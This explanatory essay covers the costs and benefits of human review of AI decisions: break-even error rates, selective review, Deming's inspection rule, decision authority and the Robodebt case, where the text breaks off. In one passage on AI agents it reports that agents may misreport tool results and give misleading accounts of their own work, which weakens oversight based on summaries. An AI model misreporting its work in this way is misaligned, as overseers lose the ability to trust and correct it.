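# The economic and institutional case for human oversight of AI in organisations

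## What human oversight is and what it costs

Human oversight of AI means people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system's outputs or actions, and have the authority to do so. Insurers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions or to prepare them for staff. Each has to choose how many people oversee the system, how much of its output they should see, and what they may do when they disagree with it. Whether oversight is worth its cost depends partly on economics: how often the system errs, what an error costs, and how many errors a person would catch. It also depends on institutions, because the organisation that pays for checking often does not bear the full cost of a mistake and has trouble telling whether anyone is really checking.

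Insurance is a useful running example. Suppose a pipe bursts and a customer sends the insurer photographs and a plumber's invoice. An AI system compares them with the policy and drafts a decision to pay, pay in part or refuse. A claims handler may or may not look at the draft before it takes effect. Real insurers are close to working this way. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* cites US survey figures showing that 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 92% of health insurers use AI, plan to, or plan to explore it. Uses in claims include analysing accident photographs, estimating settlement values and detecting fraud.

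Four parties have a stake in the draft. The insurer runs the system and pays for the checking. The reviewer, here the claims handler, checks the draft. The supplier built the system and may sell it to many insurers. The people affected are the claimant and, less visibly, the other policyholders, whose premiums fund the payouts.

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the supplier, which it calls the "provider", and the insurer, which it calls the "deployer". Article 14, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26, reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. These duties cover only systems that the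 Act classes as high-risk, and they start on 2 December 2027 for the first large group, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The same division of work applies more widely, with the supplier building the means to stop a system and the insurer paying someone to oversee it.

### In, on and over the loop

People in the field classify oversight by where the person stands relative to the "loop", the process that turns inputs into decisions. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and steps in on exceptions. A human over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results.

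*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes oversight in the loop from oversight on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. In the loop, no decision takes effect until the person acts, whereas on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person intervenes. If the burst-pipe claim is handled in the loop, the insurer pays only after a handler clicks "approve". If it is handled on the loop, the payment leaves at five o'clock unless a handler blocks it. The screen, the claim and the handler could be identical, but a distracted handler would delay the payment in the first case and let it go out unchecked in the second.

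The German insurer Allianz has both kinds of arrangement. Its *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which handles Australian claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI programs check coverage, weather records, signs of fraud and so on, and a claims professional then decides on payment, so a human is in the loop. In German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and staff receive the cases where the system is uncertain. This is selective review, in which only some cases go to a person, chosen by risk, stakes or the system's uncertainty.

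Oversight from over the loop is less familiar because nobody looks at a particular claim as it passes. A manager might allow the system to pay up to €500 unaided but never to refuse a claim, then review the results each month and adjust the limits. Baum and Laux would class this as on-the-loop oversight, in its "anticipatory" and "asynchronous" forms. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) follows an older EU vocabulary, whose third term is "human-in-command", for people who keep ultimate authority over the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses layers instead of the loop: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs over many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. An organisation can have all three layers at once, with different staff in each.

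Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that "human in the loop" now serves mainly to make systems sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes products sound clean. Allianz uses the term broadly. Its principles define human-in-the-loop oversight as designated people monitoring the AI and being able to intervene, which on Baum and Laux's account is human-on-the-loop oversight. Allianz can meet this definition and still pay half of all pet claims without anyone reading them. There may be nothing wrong with paying pet claims that way, but a customer could not tell from the phrase alone which arrangement applied to their claim.

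An approval gate also does not guarantee that anyone checks the work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), drawing on Baum and Laux, does not count approval given routinely as oversight. Gaube and colleagues add that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the control to change it. They also want oversight judged by whether harm becomes less frequent and less severe, which is a much harder standard to meet than a number of reviewers.

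Organisations seem to be moving away from having people approve everything. The interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human-in-the-loop oversight is the default today, and many expected a move to human-on-the-loop oversight as confidence in the systems grows. Defence surveillance was an exception, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology gets.

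### The costs

The most obvious cost is reviewers' time, which depends largely on the arrangement chosen. To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and a careful check takes six minutes. Checking every draft takes 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time staff. If the system refers one claim in ten, checking takes 1,000 hours at the same pace, but probably longer because the referred claims will be the harder ones. A monthly audit that samples one claim in a hundred takes 100 hours a year, plus the time managers spend setting limits and reading results.

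Human oversight also adds delay. In Project Nemo the seven programs finish in under five minutes, while the whole claim takes anything from a few hours to a day. Some of the extra time presumably goes to the payment itself, but some must be spent waiting for a person. Allianz still counts this as a large improvement on the several days that such claims took before. A few hours hardly matter for a spoiled-food claim, but they would defeat the purpose of a fraud alert on a card payment.

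Then there is everything around the reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a self-assessment list that doubles as a rough bill of materials. Among the items in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) are:

- training on the system's limits, with exercises built on known failures
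- a maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks while overseeing
- a second, independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions, and a procedure for settling disagreements
- logs of every override, with regular audits of a sample (10% is the example given)
- deliberately injected anomalies, to keep reviewers alert and measure their responses
- periodic tests of how well staff decide without the system

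Each line is a cost in salaries or software. Logging may come with the system, but someone still has to read the logs. Allianz, for example, is developing claims agents with the AI company Anthropic, and the partnership covers systems that log every decision, its rationale and its data sources. The checklist also has managers review error-detection and override figures, take refresher training themselves and re-examine the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, and their time is easy to leave out of a budget.

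Finally, reviewers can introduce errors by replacing a correct output with a wrong one, which is called a false override. If 97,000 of the insurer's 100,000 drafts are right and handlers wrongly overturn 1% of those, they create 970 errors that the system alone would not have made. A more accurate system produces more correct drafts that handlers could wrongly overturn. Gaube and colleagues count inaccuracies and biases that overseers introduce among the main ways oversight fails. The EDPS also warns against using people to prop up a bad system. In its view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in production.

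### The benefits

An insurer that pays for human checks hopes to reduce its losses by making fewer payments on fraudulent or excluded claims and fewer wrongful refusals that lead to complaints and lawsuits. It also hopes for legal protection, since a firm that can show a competent check is in a stronger position before a court or regulator than one that cannot. Checking may also preserve fallback skill, the ability of staff to do or judge the work without the AI system, which the insurer will want if the system fails or the supplier raises its price. Finally, checking can provide accountability by giving a refused claimant access to a person who can explain the decision, change it and answer for it.

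Employing reviewers does not by itself produce these benefits. A handler who approves everything prevents no losses, keeps little skill, and may not satisfy a court. The benefits also go to different people. Fewer overpayments help the insurer and its policyholders, while an explanation mostly helps the claimant, who does not set the oversight budget.

### Why the amount of checking can go wrong

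Economists call the insurer's difficulty with its reviewers a principal-agent problem. One party pays another to act for it but cannot fully observe the other's effort. ("Agent" here means the person hired, not software.) The insurer can see that a handler approved sixty drafts today, but not whether the handler read them. When the drafts are correct, as most will be, a careful handler and a careless one leave the same record.

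An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision causing it. If the system wrongly refuses the burst-pipe claim and the customer gives up, the customer bears the loss and the insurer is better off. An insurer counting only its own money would spend little on catching such errors. Some firms guard against them anyway. In the Australian food claims, for example, Allianz passes potential rejections to experienced handlers. Externalities can also be good. When one insurer's reviewers find a fault and the supplier repairs it, the supplier's other customers gain without having paid for the review.

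Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike shirking, it affects people who are trying to do the job well. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) links it to operators' trust in a system's apparent expertise, especially where the data are specialised and operators feel unqualified to object. Anchoring is a related effect. A handler who sees "refuse" before opening the file is more likely to refuse. Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that suppliers enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, and paying for more hours of review may not help if reviewers remain biased.

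### How much time checking takes now

Few organisations record the hours their staff spend checking AI output, so the available numbers come mostly from asking workers. *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed ones, from the Work AI Index 2026. The survey covered 6,000 full-time "digital workers", half in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. Respondents estimated that AI saves them roughly 11 hours a week. They also reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI usable: 2.3 hours supplying it with context, 2.2 supervising its outputs, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on other chores such as switching tools.

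The institute behind the Index belongs to Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform and so has an interest in the finding that AI tools lack context. The hours are workers' own estimates, and the sample leans towards senior staff, heavy AI users and the technology sector. Subtracting 6.4 from 11 may not give the true net saving, because some respondents may have already made that deduction in their estimates.

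Only part of the 6.4 hours is oversight. Pasting background documents into a chatbot, for example, is more like briefing a colleague than checking their work. The 2.2 hours of supervision, about a twentieth of a forty-hour week, come closest to review, but much of that time is people checking their own AI-assisted work rather than a designated reviewer checking a system. Proper checking may take longer still, since 39% of respondents admitted that they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they have not fully checked. The 6.4 hours are not simply wasted, however. Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent a larger share of their AI time on these chores than those who did not (40% against 33%).

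Official figures for time saved are much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports a March 2026 survey that asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter answered less than one hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours, and 15% more than four. AI saved no time for 10%, and 3% needed extra time because of it. Roughly seven in ten therefore gained two hours or less, which is hard to reconcile with an average of eleven. Part of the gap must come from the samples, because the Census survey covers workers generally and the Index covers only those who do most of their work on a computer. A claims department does desk work, and its saving may fall somewhere in between. If that saving is closer to two hours than eleven, a couple of hours of checking per person would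 use up most of it.

### When the system acts as well as drafts

In the example so far, the insurer's system produces one draft for the handler to check. An AI agent instead carries out a series of steps with little human direction. It might look up the policy, query a weather service, write to the customer for a missing receipt, set the amount and schedule the payment. An error at any step can carry forward into later ones. If a claim takes seven steps, each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 7% of claims contain a mistake. Some steps, such as sending a letter to a customer or transferring money, happen before anyone reads the final result.

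Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate plans, reasoning, tool requests and intermediate results faster than a person can meaningfully read them. Agents may also call a real tool with the wrong inputs or misreport what it returned, and their accounts of their own work can be misleading. Misleading accounts matter in any design where the reviewer relies on a summary. In Project Nemo, for example, one of the seven AI programs writes up the others' decisions for the human who approves payment. This saves a great deal of reading, but much of the reviewer's evidence then comes from the system under review.

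Asking for approval at every step is an unattractive fix. Seven approvals on each of 100,000 claims make 700,000 a year, and at one minute each they would take more hours than the six-minute check of every final decision. The checks would probably also be worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of permission requests stop paying attention to what they are approving.

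A more likely solution is to require human approval only for steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as refusing a claim or paying a large one, and to set limits in advance on what the agent may do alone. Baum and Laux think such limits may remain workable where agents act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to react to single decisions. Reviewers would need to be able to judge whether a €500 limit is right for ten thousand claims, which claims handlers have not usually had to do.

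## When a human check is worth its cost

Checking a draft decision helps when the draft is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. It does harm when the draft is right and the reviewer changes it anyway, and it takes time either way. The expected value of one review is therefore:

V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

Here p is the AI error rate and d is the catch rate, so p·d is the chance that the review corrects an error, and L is the loss the error would have caused. The second term covers false overrides. The draft is right with probability 1 − p, f is the false override rate, and M is the loss from each one. The last term, c, is the cost of the review itself, including any delay.

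Setting V to zero and solving for p gives the break-even error rate, above which a review saves more than it costs:

p* = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurer handles 10,000 burst-pipe claims a year. An uncaught error costs €2,000 and a false override costs €500. Handlers catch 60% of errors (measured catch rates vary with the task) and wrongly overturn 2% of correct drafts, and each review costs €8. Review breaks even when 18/1,210 of the drafts, or about 1.5%, are wrong. If 2% are wrong, the average review gains €24 from corrected errors, loses €9.80 to false overrides and costs €8. The net gain is €6.20 per review, or €62,000 if handlers review all 10,000 claims.

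False overrides cost more than the handlers' time in this example. An insurer that left false overrides out of its calculation would put the break-even rate at 0.67%, less than half the true figure, and would pay for reviews that lose money.

The formula also gives a minimum standard for reviewers. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewer's time costs nothing, and the reviewer's accuracy, a, is the same whether or not the draft is right, then V is positive only if a exceeds the system's own accuracy, 1 − p. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove this for any set of cases sent to review in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. They test it on a system that uses weather and river flow to judge whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The system was right on about 93% of the days that it passed to a reviewer. Simulated reviewers who were right 95% of the time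 raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, but those who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

### Longer checks and longer queues

A longer check finds more errors but takes more of the reviewer's time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with time. In the paper's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error takes up ten hours later. Checking takes more time than it saves if the system errs less than 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, the best length of check grows with the logarithm of the error rate, to about four minutes at 2% and twelve minutes at 10%.

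The share of finished work with an error in it stays at 0.85% as the system improves, until the system is good enough to leave unchecked. Better drafts contain fewer errors, but they also justify shorter checks, which miss a larger share of those errors, and the two effects cancel. Up to that point, a better system makes the work faster but not more accurate. The exact cancellation depends on the exponential curve. It also assumes that reviewers know the error rate and choose their effort to suit the organisation, which real reviewers may not do.

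Delay makes c harder to estimate. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team of reviewers as a queue in which the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the team's time already in use. Going from 80% to 95% busy raises this factor from 4 to 19. When a hard frost bursts pipes all over the country, spending six extra minutes on one claim delays every claim behind it. The paper shows that it is rational for a congested team to check fewer drafts, and to check those less thoroughly. Some of the errors the team misses then come back as complaints and join the same queue. The €8 in the example is an average over quiet and busy weeks, so a fixed rule based on it would be wrong in both.

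### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this problem long before organisations used AI. In chapter 15 of *Out of the Crisis*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave them a rule for inspecting incoming parts, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarises. If inspecting one part costs k1 and repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs k2, the factory should inspect every part when the fraction of bad parts is above k1/k2 and none when it is below.

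Deming's rule is the special case in which the inspector is perfect. With d = 1 and f = 0, the break-even error rate becomes c/L, which is Deming's k1/k2. For the insurer, that would be 0.4%, so if it assumed its handlers were perfect, it would review claims at a loss whenever the error rate was between 0.4% and 1.5%.

Two of Deming's examples show that the error rate alone doesn't determine whether a check is worth its cost. A television maker tested every integrated circuit at $0.30 each, when a bad one cost $30 to repair later. The break-even rate was 1% and only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so the tests wasted $17.76 on each 60-circuit television. In a department store, 0.1% of transactions contained a mistake. A check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so the break-even rate was 0.05% and the store should have checked every transaction.

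The rule allows only full review or none because it treats all parts as alike. If V is the same for every case, a firm that gains from reviewing one gains most from reviewing all, and a firm that loses on one should review none. An imperfect reviewer changes the break-even rate but not this logic. Deming criticised the standard sampling plans of his day, which tested a few items from each batch to decide whether to accept it. *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his book, describes an assembly that cost $24 to test and $780 to replace later. Because 2% were defective, below the break-even rate of 3.1%, the cheapest policy was no inspection, and the recommended military sampling plan would have doubled the total cost.

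Some of the rule's assumptions fit AI systems badly. Deming required a process in "statistical control", meaning that the fraction of bad parts varies only by chance around a steady level. Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks warn in *AI Assurance* (2026) that a cloud provider's model update can silently change an application's behaviour. An error rate of 0.5% that the insurer measured in spring may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in autumn. The rule also assumes that every bad part makes the finished product fail its final test, so the factory always finds out and bears the cost. But an insurer may never hear again from a claimant whom it wrongly refused.

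### Reviewing only some cases

An insurer that can tell which claims are more prone to error can do better than checking all of them or none. Suppose a risk score separates 1,000 claims with an 11% error rate from 9,000 with a 1% error rate. The average error rate is still 2%.

| Claims reviewed | AI error rate | Value per review | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2% | €6.20 | €62,000 |
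| The 1,000 riskiest | 11% | €115.10 | €115,100 |
| The other 9,000 | 1% | −€5.90 | −€53,100 |

Reviewing only the risky tenth of the claims is worth nearly twice as much as reviewing them all, but it lets more errors through. Handlers catch 66 of the 200 errors when they review only those claims, and 120 when they review them all. At these prices, catching the extra 54 is not worth the cost to the insurer, though the claimants affected might value it differently.

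Under the standard "cost-loss" rule, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits to a 1977 paper by Murphy, a case should go to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss that review would prevent. The threshold should depend on what the draft proposes, because errors in different directions cost different amounts. In the river study, missing a dangerously warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to review if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance is above 33%. An insurer might likewise review refusals at a much lower probability of error than small payments.

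Yu and colleagues trace such rules to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 proposed that a classifier give no answer when its confidence is low. "Learning to defer", which dates from 2018, trains the routing rule on experts' decisions as well as on the system's errors. The rule can then avoid sending a person cases they would probably also get wrong, and send them cases where they have information the system lacks.

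More elaborate routing does not reliably beat Chow's rule. In the river study, a learned estimator with six kinds of uncertainty signal ranked the system's errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but it cost 0.567 units a day and sent 44% of days to review, while Chow's rule cost 0.416 and sent 31%. Shifting the system's threshold so that it raised the alarm more readily required no reviewers and cost 0.596, compared with roughly 2.6 for the unaltered system. An organisation should probably try such an adjustment before hiring reviewers. The insurer could, for example, have the system pay doubtful small claims instead of refusing them.

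An online fact-checking experiment with human participants also supports selective review. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used it to estimate which division of labour would work best. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit.

Public agencies also use risk scores on human decisions, and the economics are the same. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) studies the US food-benefit programme SNAP, where experienced staff can double-check a caseworker's decision before the first payment. One state projected that targeted checks would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter. Staff spent under five minutes on each case because they checked only income.

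Reviewers can use a risk score to choose which case to open, but not to decide where in it to look. In Chohlas-Wood's simulations, review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined them with AI flags pointing to specific discrepancies. The simulations assume that a flag takes five minutes to check and leads to a correction 80% of the time if the error is real, while an unguided search of one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Much of the advantage comes from these assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that such flags work this well on real SNAP files.

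### When the system's confidence is wrong

Selective review depends on how well the score predicts errors. If the insurer's score were useless, both groups of claims would have a 2% error rate, and reviewing the "risky" 1,000 would gain only €6,200, while the insurer would forgo €55,800 by not reviewing the rest. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a model can be confident but wrong, so its uncertainty cannot reveal all of its failures.

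A system's confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Yu and colleagues applied their system, without retraining, to ten other river stations. It was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but Chow's rule, which refers low-confidence cases to a person, sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. An insurer that uses a system tuned on one country's claims in another country could likewise see a short review queue while the system makes many errors.

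One remedy is a separate detector for cases unlike the training data. In the river study, it flagged all days at all ten stations, so a person reviewed every case. This was the cheapest approach at eight of the stations, assuming reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. Full review seems a sensible fallback, but it gives up the savings of selective review just when the workload is largest. The detector would also miss a change that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as a court ruling that alters what an insurance policy covers.

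People may also behave differently when an AI system withholds its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI left cases to people when its predictions might mislead them. This undid part of the harm from inaccurate advice, but people missed more real problems (false negatives).

### Finding repeated faults with a small sample

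So far, the value of a review has included only its effect on the case reviewed. But reviews also provide information about the system, and one discovery can prevent many later errors. Suppose the system misreads one plumbing firm's invoices, which causes errors in 1% of drafts. If handlers recognise the error 60% of the time, a random sample of 500 claims has about a 95% chance of exposing it at least once (1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.6)^500).

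Considered individually, these 500 reviews lose €5.90 each at a 1% error rate, or about €3,000 in all. But the fault costs €200,000 over a year's 10,000 claims, so finding and repairing it halfway through the year would save about €100,000. Reviewing every claim would cost far more, and would leave the fault in place if handlers only corrected each invoice.

The benefit depends on someone noticing a pattern. Handlers would catch three errors in the sample on average, but perhaps a different handler would catch each one, and each might look like a one-off. The errors must also share a cause that the supplier can repair. The calculation assumes that handlers have a 60% chance of catching each error, independently of the others. If they all misunderstand the policy in the same way, no sample will be large enough to expose the fault.

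The sample has to be random, because reviews chosen by risk score would miss cases that the system confidently but wrongly rates as safe. Deming's opposition to sampling does not apply here, because he opposed sampling to accept or reject batches. SPC for Excel notes that even under "no inspection", a factory inspects enough to know that the supplier's process is still in control.

An organisation can also use samples to decide when to stop checking, but this takes more of them than managers might expect. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, it needs about 3/q audits with no errors. For Lijo's 0.85% threshold, that is 352 clean drafts if auditors catch every error, and nearly 590 if they catch 60%. After a major model update, the organisation arguably has to start the count again.

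### Rare and irreversible losses

Averages can mislead when most of the expected loss comes from rare events. Suppose one draft in 100,000 contains an error that would cost the insurer €50 million, perhaps by setting off a class action. If reviewers catch 60% of such errors, each review saves €300 on average from this risk alone, far more than it costs. But at 10,000 claims a year, such an error would occur only about once a decade. In about nine years out of ten, the review team would have no such error to catch, and a manager might cut the team.

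Data will not settle the matter either. For a €50 million loss, the break-even error rate is roughly one in 1.7 million, and showing that the system's error rate is lower would take about five million audits with no errors. Deming found the same problem in manufacturing. If one part in 5,000 is defective, inspecting 80,000 parts finds about 16 bad ones, which still leaves a standard error of 25%, and the process may have changed in the meantime. For much rarer failures, he thought inspecting finished products could never provide the information, and he recommended taking measurements inside the process. Similarly, the insurer might track the average payout or the share of refusals, which could shift before a disaster happens.

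V also gives one €50 million loss the same weight as 25,000 losses of €2,000. A large insurer can absorb the small losses over several years as a cost of business, but a small insurer might not survive the single large one. A firm in that position should pay more than the average loss to avoid it, as its own customers do when they buy insurance.

The loss from an error, L, is larger when the error can't be reversed. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim but pays a month later after the claimant complains, most of the harm is undone, whereas money transferred to a fraudster may never be recovered. Two decisions with the same error rate and the same amount at stake can therefore justify very different checks.

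It often helps to limit a possible loss instead of estimating its probability. A €500 cap on automatic payments limits the damage from any single claim, though not from a fault that repeats across thousands. Holding large transfers for a day gives people time to object. The timing of a check also matters. Deming observed that the cost of a defect grows quickly, perhaps tenfold, with each stage of production, which is also a reason to check an AI agent's work before it sends money.

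A second reviewer is another common safeguard. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors would together miss 16% if their mistakes were independent. But if both start from the same persuasive AI draft, they will tend to miss the same errors, so the second reviewer may help much less.

### Who should have final authority

Whether to pay for a review and who should make the final decision are separate questions. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model the second question with an organisation, an employee and an AI system. The organisation must pick one of several options, most of them bad. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E. The employee finds their own favourite with probability e, and raising e takes effort that the organisation cannot simply order. The organisation gets only a fraction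 α of the best option's value from the employee's favourite, so a low α means their interests conflict. The party with authority chooses first, and the other's suggestion counts only if that party has found nothing.

When the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so the employee works less and may, in the paper's words, "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the employee authority restores some of that effort, but the organisation then gets the employee's preferred option more often instead of its own. If E is at least as high as α, the AI should always decide. When the AI is weak, a well-aligned employee whose effort responds strongly to being in charge should keep the decision. At the insurer, a handler who cares about settling claims correctly would be a better candidate for authority than one who mainly wants to close files quickly.

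A better AI can leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the employee's interests match the organisation's completely, the AI has authority, and the cost of effort rises with its square. In the simplest version of the model, an employee working without AI always finds the best option, which is worth 1. With an AI that finds it half the time, the employee makes half the effort and also finds it only half the time, so the expected value falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With an AI that finds it nine times in ten, the expected value is 0.91, which is still lower than without AI.

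Athey and colleagues conclude that organisations may sometimes prefer an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows. Where the employee has authority, they may even prefer a biased AI, because the employee will work to avoid the choices it would make. An insurer seems unlikely to ask a supplier for either. In practice, if people work less beside a more accurate system, the organisation gains less from it than its accuracy suggests. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) also model workers who choose how much effort to put into checking. They find that a tiny difference in checking ability can switch a worker from verifying to not verifying.

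The Athey model doesn't count the work the AI saves as a benefit to the organisation, although that saving is usually the reason for buying it. In the model's basic version, the AI either finds the right option or reports nothing, so it is never confidently wrong. Adding confident errors would presumably strengthen the case for human authority, as long as the person could recognise them.

### The numbers organisations rarely have

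Ordinary operations produce almost none of the inputs to the formula. Logs record that a handler changed a draft, but not whether the change was right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes recording four outcomes of review: errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct outputs the reviewer needlessly changed, and ambiguous cases sent to someone else. The first two give the catch rate. The third, divided by the number of correct outputs reviewed, gives the false override rate. To fill in these categories, someone must establish the right answer independently, even for drafts the handler approved without comment. Few firms will want to pay for this third decision on a claim, after the AI's and the handler's.

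The gaps matter because modest changes in the catch rate or the rate of wrong overturns can turn a gain into a loss. An insurer that has measured neither rate does not know whether its review team makes or loses money. In the example of 10,000 claims with a 2% error rate, reviewing every claim gains €62,000 if handlers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct drafts. Catching 80% of the errors raises the gain to €142,000, while catching 40% produces a loss of €18,000. If handlers catch 60% but wrongly overturn 5% of correct drafts, the loss is €85,000.

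Losses are no easier to establish. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, argued that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness or the future business lost because of it. He suspected that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949 if they had relied on cost-benefit analysis. He also described a company that reduced its recorded defects by removing eight of its ten inspectors, after which customers began returning the products. An organisation that stops reviewing AI output will likewise record fewer errors.

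Federal law requires each state to re-examine a random sample of SNAP cases every month, with fresh interviews and new evidence, so states have a measured error rate in dollars. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. A review that prevents an error is therefore worth far more to a state just above 6% than to one well below it.

Organisations without such figures have to guess, and in Lijo's example it is worse to guess too low an error rate than too high. A reviewer who underestimates the system's error rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the effect of escaped errors, provided that the true rate is high enough for both beliefs to justify some checking. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses about seven minutes, all of it on unnecessary checks.

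## What automation without review has cost

An organisation that has not measured its own error rates can still learn from others that stopped checking automated decisions. Public agencies provide the best-documented cases, because courts, auditors and inquiries can demand their records. Two large past cases, in Australia and the US state of Michigan, are relevant even though neither agency used anything like a current AI model. Their costs came from applying unchecked decisions to many thousands of people, which an organisation can do with any kind of software.

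### One fault, many cases

A person who misunderstands a policy makes mistakes only in their own cases. Suppose 20 handlers at the insurer share 100,000 claims a year equally, and one of them wrongly believes that the policy excludes pipes under the floor. If 2% of claims involve such pipes, that handler wrongly refuses about 100 people. A system with the same mistake built in refuses 2,000. The system may not make more errors in total, because the other 19 handlers will have misunderstandings of their own. But it repeats the same error, so the insurer faces 2,000 people with the same grievance, who can sue together.

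Software can also finish a job before anyone notices a problem. A handler might need months to get through a backlog of old claims, long enough that a colleague may spot a mistake, but a system can do the same work overnight.

Organisations often discover human mistakes through disagreement, as when two handlers settle similar claims differently, a customer complains, and a manager asks which handler is right. Software that applies one wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, so this clue is missing, and the organisation may learn of the fault only from the people it has harmed. Those people may not know that the decision was wrong, or that thousands of others received the same one.

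Once somebody finds the cause of a repeated software fault, engineers can repair it in one place and search the logs for every affected case, whereas the scattered errors of 20 handlers are much harder to trace. Repeated faults can also occur without software. A wrong paragraph in the claims manual would mislead all 20 handlers, though more slowly.

The bill for such a fault has several parts:

- direct loss, such as payments to fraudsters or sales lost while a website is down
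- correction, meaning the work of finding the affected cases and deciding them again
- compensation to the people harmed
- legal cost, including lawyers and public inquiries
- lost trust, as customers leave or citizens stop cooperating
- harm that nobody ever compensates, because the victims gave up, missed a deadline or suffered something that money cannot repair

News reports often count the money an organisation pays back as a cost of the error, which can mislead. If the insurer wrongly refuses €1 million of claims and pays them a year later, the costs of the error are the other items on the list, not the €1 million, which the insurer owed all along.

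### Robodebt

The Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a fixed rule, not AI. The minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The news agency AAP reported that the government hoped to save billions of dollars.

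The rule was "income averaging". A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the scheme spread the annual income evenly across the year. A student might earn A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$20,800 averages A$800 a fortnight, so they would appear to have earned A$800 in every fortnight on benefits and hidden it. An expert report for the Royal Commission, which its author summarised in The Conversation, found that students were especially unlikely to have steady earnings across the tax year, because it does not coincide with the academic year.

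The missing step was for someone to check payslips or other evidence of what the person had really earned. The Royal Commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without such evidence "patently unreliable". It also describes a rushed start and officials who went to great lengths to oblige ministers on "a quest for savings".

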